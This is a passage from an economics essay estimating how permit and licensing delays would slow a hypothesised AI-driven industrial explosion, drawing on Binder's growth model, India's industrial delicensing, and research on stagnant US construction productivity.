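5. Binder then finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

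In symbols, the fastest growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry. $A$ holds the materials that each dollar of output uses up, $D$ the spending needed to replace worn-out capital, and $B$ the capital needed to produce that dollar each year. The last term is therefore the new capital that growth requires.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which $100 of factories and machines produce $200 of goods a year. Materials use up $105 and repairs and replacements another $15, which leaves $80 for new factories and machines. The capital can then grow at a rate of 0.8 a year.

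These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the rate. The table shows how each added complication changes Binder's estimate for plants that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance pauses.

| What the model includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
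| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy couldn't immediately grow this fast, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. Binder (2026) estimates in a shorter account, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Binder doesn't convert these figures for physical output into GDP, because prices would change too much for the result to mean anything.

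Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5% in the fastest-growing mix, and machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1%. If 71% of construction still needed a building permit, as in the United States today, building permits alone would cover about 14% of output. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, since relative prices would shift, but such a boom would bring building departments a lot of work.

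### How delay enters the model

The 0.59 a year includes delays, which Binder based on construction times, not permit times. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months.

The effective lag is about half the construction time, because a builder spreads payments over the project. In a six-month project, money spent on the foundations is tied up for six months, while money spent on the last machine is tied up for almost no time. The average is about three months. The six-month lag used to calculate the 0.59 therefore corresponds to about a year of construction.

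Without costlier mining or any delay for equipment, longer lags for structures change the growth rate as follows:

| Effective lag for structures | Growth rate a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| 3 months | 0.73 |
| 6 months | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.49 |

If every new building sat idle for two years waiting for a permit, the doubling time would lengthen from about 11 months to 17. That is a large effect, but the economy would still double many times faster than the American economy does today.

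Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with Binder, describes the result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The table loosely supports this if heavy regulation means a two-year lag for structures, but it doesn't include a case where one essential item takes far longer than the rest.

In a later part of the series, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory time entirely and that builders match the fastest construction times on record. Adding leaner production methods raises the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating what is physically possible, but a forecast would also need a reason to expect governments to give up hearings, reviews and inspections, or to finish them almost instantly.

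Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Regulation is a good example of the difference between possible and likely.

### A small share with a long delay

Binder's table applies one delay to all structures, which make up about half of the capital. To see what happens when approval covers less of the capital but takes longer, one can use a much simpler equation:

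$$g\left[s\,e^{gL} + (1 - s)\right] = a$$

Here $s$ is the share of capital that needs approval, $L$ is the effective lag in years, and $a$ is the growth rate without lags. The equation follows from how much the economy has to spend today on each kind of capital. Capital that needs no approval starts work at once, so this year's spending on it only has to cover this year's needs. Capital that needs approval starts work $L$ years after it is paid for, when the economy will be $e^{gL}$ times as large, so spending on it has to be larger by the same factor.

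Take $a = 0.8$, which is close to Binder's rate without lags. If half of all capital waits two years, growth falls to about 0.46 a year. If only 5% of capital waits ten years, growth falls further, to about 0.34. Putting more exact values back into the equation confirms both results:

$$0.4575 \times (0.5 \times 2.497 + 0.5) \approx 0.80$$

$$0.3356 \times (0.05 \times 28.67 + 0.95) \approx 0.80$$

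A small approved share can therefore slow growth more than a large one. In the second case, the economy has to pay for about 29 times as much approved capital as it is putting into use at the time. This capital is only 5% of what each factory needs, but it takes up about 60% of all investment spending, and most of that money is tied up in unfinished or idle projects.

The table gives the growth rate for other combinations.

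| Approved share of capital | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A 5% share slows growth as much as a 50% share with a two-year lag once its own lag reaches about six years.

Approval delays also limit the gain from better technology. Suppose that, with improved machines, the growth rate without delays would double from 0.8 to 1.6. With half of the capital waiting two years for approval, growth would rise only from 0.46 to 0.67. With 5% of the capital waiting ten years, it would rise from 0.34 to 0.41.

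The same delay would have little effect at today's growth rates. Making 5% of capital wait ten years would lower growth from 3.1% a year to about 3.05%. A country could have a very slow licensing system for decades without noticing much effect on its total output, then find that the system seriously limited growth in a boom.

These results are an illustration, not a forecast, because the equation treats the economy as a single good, reinvests all output and keeps the approved share fixed. It also slightly overstates how much delay slows growth. With an approved share of one half and a starting value of Binder's 0.79, the equation gives 0.66, 0.57 and 0.45 for lags of six months, one year and two years, compared with 0.68, 0.60 and 0.49 in Binder's full model. One reason for the difference is that the full model allows for the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates, which is already included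 in the prices in the official data.

Ten years is also an extreme value for an effective lag. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia took about four years to license and more than eleven to build. If the owners had spent the construction money evenly, it would have been tied up for five and a half years on average. With that lag on 5% of capital, growth would be 0.48. An effective lag of ten years would require something like a twenty-year construction project, or finished plants that stood idle for many years.

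### Ways around the delay

Firms wouldn't simply accept such a delay. The next table changes one assumption at a time for both examples.

| Assumption | Half of capital, 2 years | 5% of capital, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| The approved share is half as large | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| The lag is half as long | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Lags vary widely around the same average | 0.52 | 0.61 |
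| An unapproved substitute costs three times as much | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Firms spend only 5% of the cost before approval | 0.74 | 0.53 |

#### Substitutes

When the approved item is a small part of costs, firms can pay a lot to avoid it. If a substitute costs three times as much, a factory whose approved part was 5% of its total cost becomes only 10% more expensive, and growth recovers to 0.73. Firms would gain from switching even if the substitute cost 28 times as much. In the other example, where the substitute would replace half of their capital, firms would rather wait two years than pay more than about two and a half times the price.

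A small share can therefore hold back growth severely only if nothing can replace it, even at a very high price. Few goods meet that condition, and reactors don't, because other power plants can generate the same electricity. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that has given up fossil fuels grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. If approval rules prevented new reactors, growth in that scenario would fall by only a tenth. The true gap is probably wider, because four hours of storage wouldn't get a mainly solar grid through the night. But most countries could still use fossil fuels, and growth in the model is 0.58 a year even if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital as today.

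Buildings are harder to replace than reactors because most machines need a structure around them. Firms can use existing buildings for a while, but growth this fast would fill them within months. The example with a half share and a moderate delay is therefore the more realistic of the two, although better rules or standard designs could shorten its delay too.

#### Applying early

The effective lag includes only the time money is tied up. A firm that waits two years for a permit before buying land, steel or machines loses time but has little capital idle. If it spends 5% of the cost on designs and fees up front and the rest only after getting the permit, growth in the first example is 0.74, not far below the 0.80 without any delay.

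To keep growing at that rate, though, firms have to apply long before they need the buildings. An economy growing at 0.74 a year becomes more than four times as large in two years, so firms would have to apply today for more than four times as many buildings as they are opening. That seems possible if they expect the boom to last. In the ten-year example, they would have to apply for about 200 times as many plants as they are opening, and it is hard to imagine any board or authority accepting that.

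Manufacturers already make smaller bets of this kind. In *The Bullwhip*, Leng, Liu and colleagues (2024) study suppliers that have to start production well before their customers need the goods. A supplier whose product takes three months to reach a carmaker has to act on the demand it expects three months from now. When a rise in demand signals a larger rise to come, suppliers far from the buyer react more strongly than those close to it. The researchers estimate that this type of demand accounts for about 75% of the volatility in American manufacturing supply chains. Permit applications could swing in the same way, giving a building department more than it can handle one year and little to do a few years later.

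Early applications also go out of date. Under the International Building Code, a permit normally expires if work doesn't begin within 180 days, though the building department can extend it. Improving the design in the meantime can require another review.

Applying early doesn't help with approvals that come after most of the money has been spent, such as a building's final inspection or a reactor's operating licence.

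#### Waiting for something else

Approval adds no delay when the firm has to wait longer for something else. A six-month permit doesn't delay a builder who has to wait a year for a transformer. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel estimate waiting times by comparing firms' unfilled orders with their monthly deliveries. American manufacturers had a little over five months of unfilled orders on average, ranging from a few days for printing ink to two years for guided missiles and spacecraft.

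This protection would weaken in an AI-driven boom. If automated factories delivered the transformer in three weeks, the same six-month permit would become the longest wait in the project.

#### Unequal waits

The equation assumes that every approved item waits equally long. If some waits are short and others very long, growth falls less, because some capital starts producing early and its output can be reinvested sooner. The fourth row of the table assumes that the same fraction of waiting projects is approved each year. With an average lag of ten years, about a tenth of them start within the first year, and growth is 0.61 instead of 0.34.

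Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar assumption when they test whether slow investment would prevent explosive growth. In their model, spending on AI systems produces working systems gradually over the following years. They find that delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly. A licensing system with a fast track for some applicants would behave more like their model than like a model with a fixed ten-year wait, if the fast-tracked plants could do the same job as the others.

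#### A shift towards goods that need no approval

If approved goods are slow to arrive, firms will also change what they build. They might choose machines that work outdoors, fit more equipment into each building, or expand industries that need fewer permits. When the delay is long, these changes help less than shortening it would. In the ten-year example, halving the approved share raises growth only from 0.34 to 0.38, whereas halving the lag raises it to 0.51.

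Spending may even shift toward goods that need approval. As goods that don't need it become cheap and plentiful, people and firms spend more of their money on whatever remains scarce. The number of machines that need no approval could rise a hundredfold while the share of GDP that needs approval went up, as it did in the example with the 90% cut.

#### Machines that wait with the building

Unexpected delays can be worse than the equation suggests. A data centre's building is about 7% of its capital, and the owner can time the server purchases to match the expected opening date. If a one-year wait affects only the building, growth in an economy made up of such projects would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. If the wait is always unexpected and begins after the servers have arrived, all of the capital sits idle and growth would fall to 0.49. A slow authority that keeps to its timetable may therefore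 do less harm than a faster but unpredictable one.

Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel point out that delays also add up along a supply chain. If a turbine factory waits a year for its permit, and each power plant that uses its turbines waits another year, the first electricity arrives two years late. They find that longer production times matter most in industries that both buy from and sell to many others.

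### Could production move elsewhere?

Binder accepts that regulation "will undoubtedly slow deployment" but thinks it very unlikely to stop an industrial explosion. If one American state keeps the robots out, companies will build in the next state, which then collects the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China soon has a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless every other country also kept to it, because any country that allowed the robots could become vastly richer within a few years.

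Companies can move to places that will approve their projects, which is a good reply to the fear of a worldwide halt. This reply works best for site approval. A company that can't get a permit for a steelworks in California can try Texas or the Gulf states, and the steel will be just as useful. Moving helps less with products that need approval where people use them. An airliner built in a country without an aviation authority still couldn't carry passengers between American cities. Importing countries can also block goods because of where they were made, as the United States did with foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026.

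A country with permissive laws still needs ports, a large power supply and access to machines that only a few firms make, and whoever controls those can impose conditions. Permissive countries may also be hard to find if one counts all official approval. The share of GDP that needs such approval appears to be higher in China than in the United States, though Chinese authorities may decide faster.

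Binder makes two further arguments that work less well for approval than for the obstacles they address. One is about tasks that AI can't do. Binder writes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone else could move into that task. But those extra workers can't get a permit approved any sooner.

A delay that happens only once postpones the boom, which then proceeds at full speed. The other argument, that the time companies take to adopt AI hardly matters, is right about this kind of delay, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 and a few years are small by comparison. But an approval that every new generation of factories needs lowers the growth rate itself, so the economy falls further and further behind where it would have been without the approval.

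The gap would also put governments under pressure. Suppose two countries start with industries of equal size. One grows at 0.79 a year, while the other, where buildings wait two years for approval, grows at 0.49. After five years, the slower country's industry would be less than a quarter the size of the other's. Its government could close most of the difference in growth rates by cutting the wait to three months, without exempting any buildings from approval.

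## Evidence from licensing in India and from construction

From 1951, Indian manufacturers needed a government licence for most big decisions about their factories. The government dropped this requirement for some industries in 1985 and for most of the rest in 1991, so economists could compare these industries with those that still needed licences. American construction provides less clear evidence. Local controls on building projects tightened from about 1970, around the time builders' productivity stopped growing.

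### The Indian licence

India's Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951 required a firm to get a licence to open a factory, expand one significantly, start a new product line or move. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) explains that the licences let the government divide the output targets in its national plans among firms. The act covered all the main industries in registered manufacturing, meaning factories with more than 10 workers and electric power, or more than 20 workers without it. These factories produced about 9% of output in the main Indian states.

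Each licence also limited how much the firm could produce, according to *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions* (Chari, 2009). Officials enforced the limit by controlling the firm's supply of coal and other essential materials. Under their guidelines, they were supposed to judge a new project by whether existing factories could meet the demand that officials projected. They could therefore reject a safe, well-designed factory because they thought the country had enough factories of that kind.

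Small projects were exempt from licensing. In 1982 the limit was 50 million rupees, and a firm could also expand an existing factory by up to 25% without a licence. Business groups with assets above 200 million rupees couldn't use these exemptions.

Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi began the reforms in 1985. The industries he freed from licensing ranged from lanterns and pressure cookers to machine tools, transformers and steam turbines. In 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis, Narasimha Rao's government ended licensing for nearly all the others. The table gives the share of registered manufacturing that was freed, as measured by Aghion and colleagues.

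| Freed share of | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | 0% | 37% | 39% | 91% |
| Output | 0% | 48% | 57% | 93% |
| Employment | 0% | 43% | 48% | 88% |

The 1985 figures probably overstate the first reform, because Aghion and colleagues count an industry as freed even if the government freed only part of it. Chari uses narrower categories and finds that the government freed 41 of 211 industries in 1985. In 1983, those 41 produced 24% of output and employed 16% of workers.

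### Output, factories and productivity after the reforms

Aghion and colleagues followed an average of 64 industries in 16 states from 1980 to 1997. They compared how each industry changed after the government freed it from licensing with how still-licensed industries changed over the same years. The number of factories rose by about 6% more in the freed industries. Output rose by about 3% more, but the margin of error runs from 5% less to 12% more, so the reform may have had no effect on average output.

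The average hides large differences between states. Relative to still-licensed industries, output in freed industries rose in nine states and fell in seven.

Labour law explains part of the difference. Indian states can amend the national law on industrial disputes. The researchers scored each amendment as plus one if it favoured workers and minus one if it favoured employers, then added up each state's scores. For every extra point in the workers' favour, the effect of delicensing on output was about 5% lower. By 1997 output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, the states most favourable to employers, was about 10% higher than it would have been if labour law had made no difference to the reform's effects. In West Bengal, the state most favourable to workers, it was 18% lower.

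Aghion and colleagues think that firms entered and expanded mainly in the states that favoured employers, and that prices then fell and less productive firms in other states shrank or closed. If so, the reform moved a lot of production between states, which would help explain why the average effect on output was so small. States where banks had opened more branches also gained more.

Two checks support the finding about labour law. Industries that had grown faster before 1985 were no more likely to be in the first group, so the government doesn't seem to have selected industries for their past growth. The researchers also reran the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen reform dates. In 93 of those runs, the link with labour law was weaker than with the real dates.

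#### Chari's estimate for 1985

Chari looked only at the 1985 reform, using factory data from two years before it and two years after. Between 1985 and 1988, existing factories in the freed industries grew, and average output per factory rose by roughly 22% more than in other industries, after adjusting for closures. Between 1988 and 1991, new firms entered. The number of factories grew by about 36% more than in other industries, and average factory size fell almost back to its earlier level relative to other industries.

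Chari's explanation is that existing firms could expand as soon as the limits went, while new firms took longer to enter. In a model based on this idea, the licence works like an entry fee plus a tax that gets heavier as a factory grows. The growth of factories before 1988 shows how heavy the tax had been, and the later arrival of new firms shows how high the fee had been. Together they imply that the reform raised productivity in the freed industries by about 22%, with three-quarters of the gain coming from easier entry and a quarter from freedom to expand. (The paper's abstract swaps these two fractions, but the calculations support this version.)

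The 22% estimate is less certain than the factory counts. Chari had no data that followed individual factories over time, so the estimate depends on the model, which assumes perfect competition. It also depends on the growth in factory size, which has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. One direct check supports the general idea, since workers in the freed industries became much more concentrated in the most productive factories between 1985 and 1988, while concentration hardly changed in other industries.

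The gain from the whole 1985 reform could be larger, because the government also loosened the rules for industries that stayed under licence. It tripled the exemption limit to 150 million rupees and let firms expand a factory by up to 49% without a licence. Comparing these industries with the delicensed ones misses any benefit both groups received.

Even a 22% gain was small for the economy as a whole. If the freed industries made up 24% of a sector that produced 9% of output, the gain was worth about 0.5% of total output. Spread over the six years to 1991, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

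#### The reforms of 1991

The second reform freed more industries, but its effect is harder to measure because the government also cut tariffs and opened the country to foreign investment. Chari's data stop in 1991 for this reason. The economist Ann Harrison attributes the rise in Indian manufacturers' average productivity between 1985 and 2004 to the trade and investment reforms. Her explanation is compatible with Chari's result for the 1980s, but it is a reason not to credit the end of licensing with all the later growth.

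Ending the licences didn't make it easy for new firms to become large either. In *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size*, Alfaro and Chari (2014) found many more small firms after delicensing, but large established firms kept growing and stayed dominant. They suggest that small firms still faced other obstacles to growth. (This is Anusha Chari, not the author of the 1985 study.)

### Fifty years of falling construction productivity

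Value added per construction worker in the United States was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022). Construction productivity grew quickly in the 1950s and much of the 1960s, but by 2020 it was below its 1950 level. Manufacturing productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

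Construction is a large enough industry for its productivity to matter nationally. That productivity fell by about 1% a year after 1970. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if it had instead risen by 1% a year, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10% higher. They weight construction by its sales, which average 9% of GDP, as in Hulten's theorem.

Goolsbee and Syverson find little support for several common explanations of the decline. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the rest of the economy, so builders didn't fall behind in equipment. The prices of materials rose about as fast as prices in general, and wages rose only slightly faster than elsewhere. Profit margins hardly changed. They don't test regulation as a cause, so they assign no share of the decline to it.

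#### Is the decline real?

The size of the decline depends heavily on the price index used to remove inflation from the output figures. The index for construction has risen by about 5.5% a year since 1970, compared with 3.4% for the economy as a whole. With the economy-wide index, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity everywhere else. The construction index could still be right, because prices would also rise quickly if builders were becoming less efficient. But if statisticians have missed improvements in the quality of buildings, the true decline is smaller.

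Counting houses avoids the problem. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. But homes became larger, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth across the economy. For housing at least, it seems safer to say that productivity has stagnated than that it has fallen by 40%.

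### Land-use rules and small builders

D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, argue that regulation is partly to blame. Local governments approve building projects before work starts, whereas federal rules on manufacturing mostly involve checks afterwards. Their theory has four steps:

1. Large projects are less likely to win approval than small ones, because neighbours object to them more.
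2. Builders therefore propose smaller projects.
3. A builder can't supervise a hundred sites with two houses each as well as two sites with a hundred houses each, so building firms stay small.
4. Small firms gain less from new technology, so they invest less in it.

In this theory, barriers to entering an industry reduce the number of firms, but the remaining firms grow larger and have more reason to invest. By contrast, approving each project separately makes it harder to build and keeps the builders small.

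Several facts fit the theory. Firms with fewer than five employees employ two-fifths of the workers who build new single-family homes, compared with 2% of workers in manufacturing. Home-building firms with at least 500 employees complete about four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. Large developments have also become less common. If neighbouring houses built within two years of each other are counted as one project, the largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new homes in 1950–51 and 24% in 2018–19.

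The timing is also consistent with land-use rules holding back home building. The number of homes built per worker rose steeply from the mid-1930s to about 1970, which suggests that home building can become more productive. Court cases about land use became much more common after about 1973, just as home building began to fall behind car making. But the early 1970s also brought an oil crisis and new federal laws on workplace safety and the environment, so we can't conclude from the timing that land-use rules were the cause.

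#### Two numbers that don't measure the same thing

Comparing cities gives the most direct evidence. D'Amico and colleagues use a survey that scores how strictly local governments regulate housing. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness, roughly the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco, is associated with 5.4% lower revenue per construction employee and about 20% fewer homes built per resident. Strict cities differ from lenient ones in other ways, and the researchers can adjust for only some of them, such as population and house prices.

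If the 5.4% were entirely due to regulation, it would take more than nine such increases to produce a 40% decline. But this calculation probably understates the effect of regulation, because a comparison of cities misses anything that affects them all. If strict rules discourage builders from inventing better methods, builders in lenient cities go without those methods too.

D'Amico and colleagues also calculate that home builders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturing firms. This assumes that size causes half of the productivity gap between large and small builders. If it causes only a tenth, the gain is 12%. Some large builders are surely large because they were good builders to begin with. They also write that the exercise "tells us nothing about why construction firms are so small", so the 60% is an estimate of how much productivity the industry might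 lose by having small firms, whatever made them small. The paper's April 2026 version gives the same figure.

ITIF (2025), an American think tank, summarises the research less carefully, saying that productivity fell by 40% "as a result" of stricter land-use rules. D'Amico and colleagues give no percentage for regulation's share of the decline.

### Other explanations for the stagnation

Brian Potter, who writes about the construction industry, doubts that regulation is the main cause. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) compares many productivity measures and finds that nearly all show stagnation or decline. For example, builders needed 85 hours of work for every 100 square feet of housing in 1962 and need about 86.5 today. One study of 200 building tasks found improvement on average between 1976 and 1998, but Potter's own comparison of 40 tasks did not.

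Other countries have similar trends, though their land-use rules differ. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole. Many of these countries may also have tightened their building rules, so the comparison doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, but it is evidence against any explanation that relies only on American local politics.

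Potter mostly blames the nature of the work. Every site has its own shape, soil and connections, and about 20,000 American authorities issue permits with different requirements. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family homes. Building homes in factories hasn't saved much because the parts are bulky to transport and need extra strength to survive the journey. Materials such as timber and concrete are already about as cheap as factories can make them.

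Some of these problems are partly regulatory, since a national building code would let factories produce more identical homes. Potter accepts that land-use rules may have kept firms small, and also blames a wider growth in regulation and paperwork, but doesn't quantify any of these causes.

Potter also questions homes per worker, the main long-run measure D'Amico and colleagues use. New homes have grown from about 1,500 to more than 2,500 square feet, and a larger share of residential spending now goes to renovation, which adds workers without adding homes. D'Amico and colleagues accept that correcting for both could turn the decline into stagnation, but they don't think it could produce anything like the growth in manufacturing.

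D'Amico and colleagues and Potter disagree about how much weight to give the decades before 1970. D'Amico and colleagues argue that builders improved as fast as carmakers in that period, until regulation stopped them. Potter points out that construction costs have almost always risen at least as fast as other prices, as far back as the records go. If that is right, building was hard to make cheaper even when approval was easy, and lighter regulation would give construction only part of the growth that manufacturing has had.

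### From these cases to an industrial boom

India's licences were meant to limit quantity, but most hardware approval isn't. A building department has to approve a warehouse that complies with the code, even if the town already has plenty. A safety check therefore probably does less damage than an Indian licence covering the same share of output. The closest modern match to India's licences is China's refusal to accept filings for new steel and cement plants. American zoning falls between safety checks and Indian licences, since it limits how much a developer may build on a plot.

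A safety check can limit how many factories open if the authority can't keep up with applications. If an office can review 100 factories a year and 400 apply, at most 100 can open that year, even if the law wasn't meant to limit the number. Such a backlog is unlikely at ordinary growth rates, but an industrial boom could easily produce one.

Neither case measures what waiting costs in a fast-growing economy. India and the United States were growing by only a few percent a year, and the studies compare productivity and output between industries or cities without recording how long anyone waited for permission. These studies therefore can't confirm or refute the calculations for an economy that could double every year or two.

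The Indian reform suggests that removing an approval may not help quickly, because new factories appeared in large numbers only three to six years after 1985. An economy capable of doubling every year could grow eightfold in three years, so a government that waited for shortages before reforming its approvals might lose a lot of growth. But AI-run firms would presumably enter a deregulated industry faster than Indian firms did in the 1980s.

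India's experience also shows that other obstacles can hold factories back once an approval is no longer required. Labour law would matter less in factories without workers, but finance, electricity and land would still matter. If a country exempted factories from building permits, grid connections could limit them almost as much as the permits had.

In Binder's growth model, approval only delays capital, which is just as productive once it starts work. If D'Amico and colleagues are right, approving every construction project separately also makes builders less productive, because it keeps them small and discourages them from investing in better methods. This effect might weaken in an AI boom, because it depends on builders being unable to supervise many small sites at once. A company whose AI could manage hundreds of sites would have less reason to stay small, even if it still needed a permit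 for each one.
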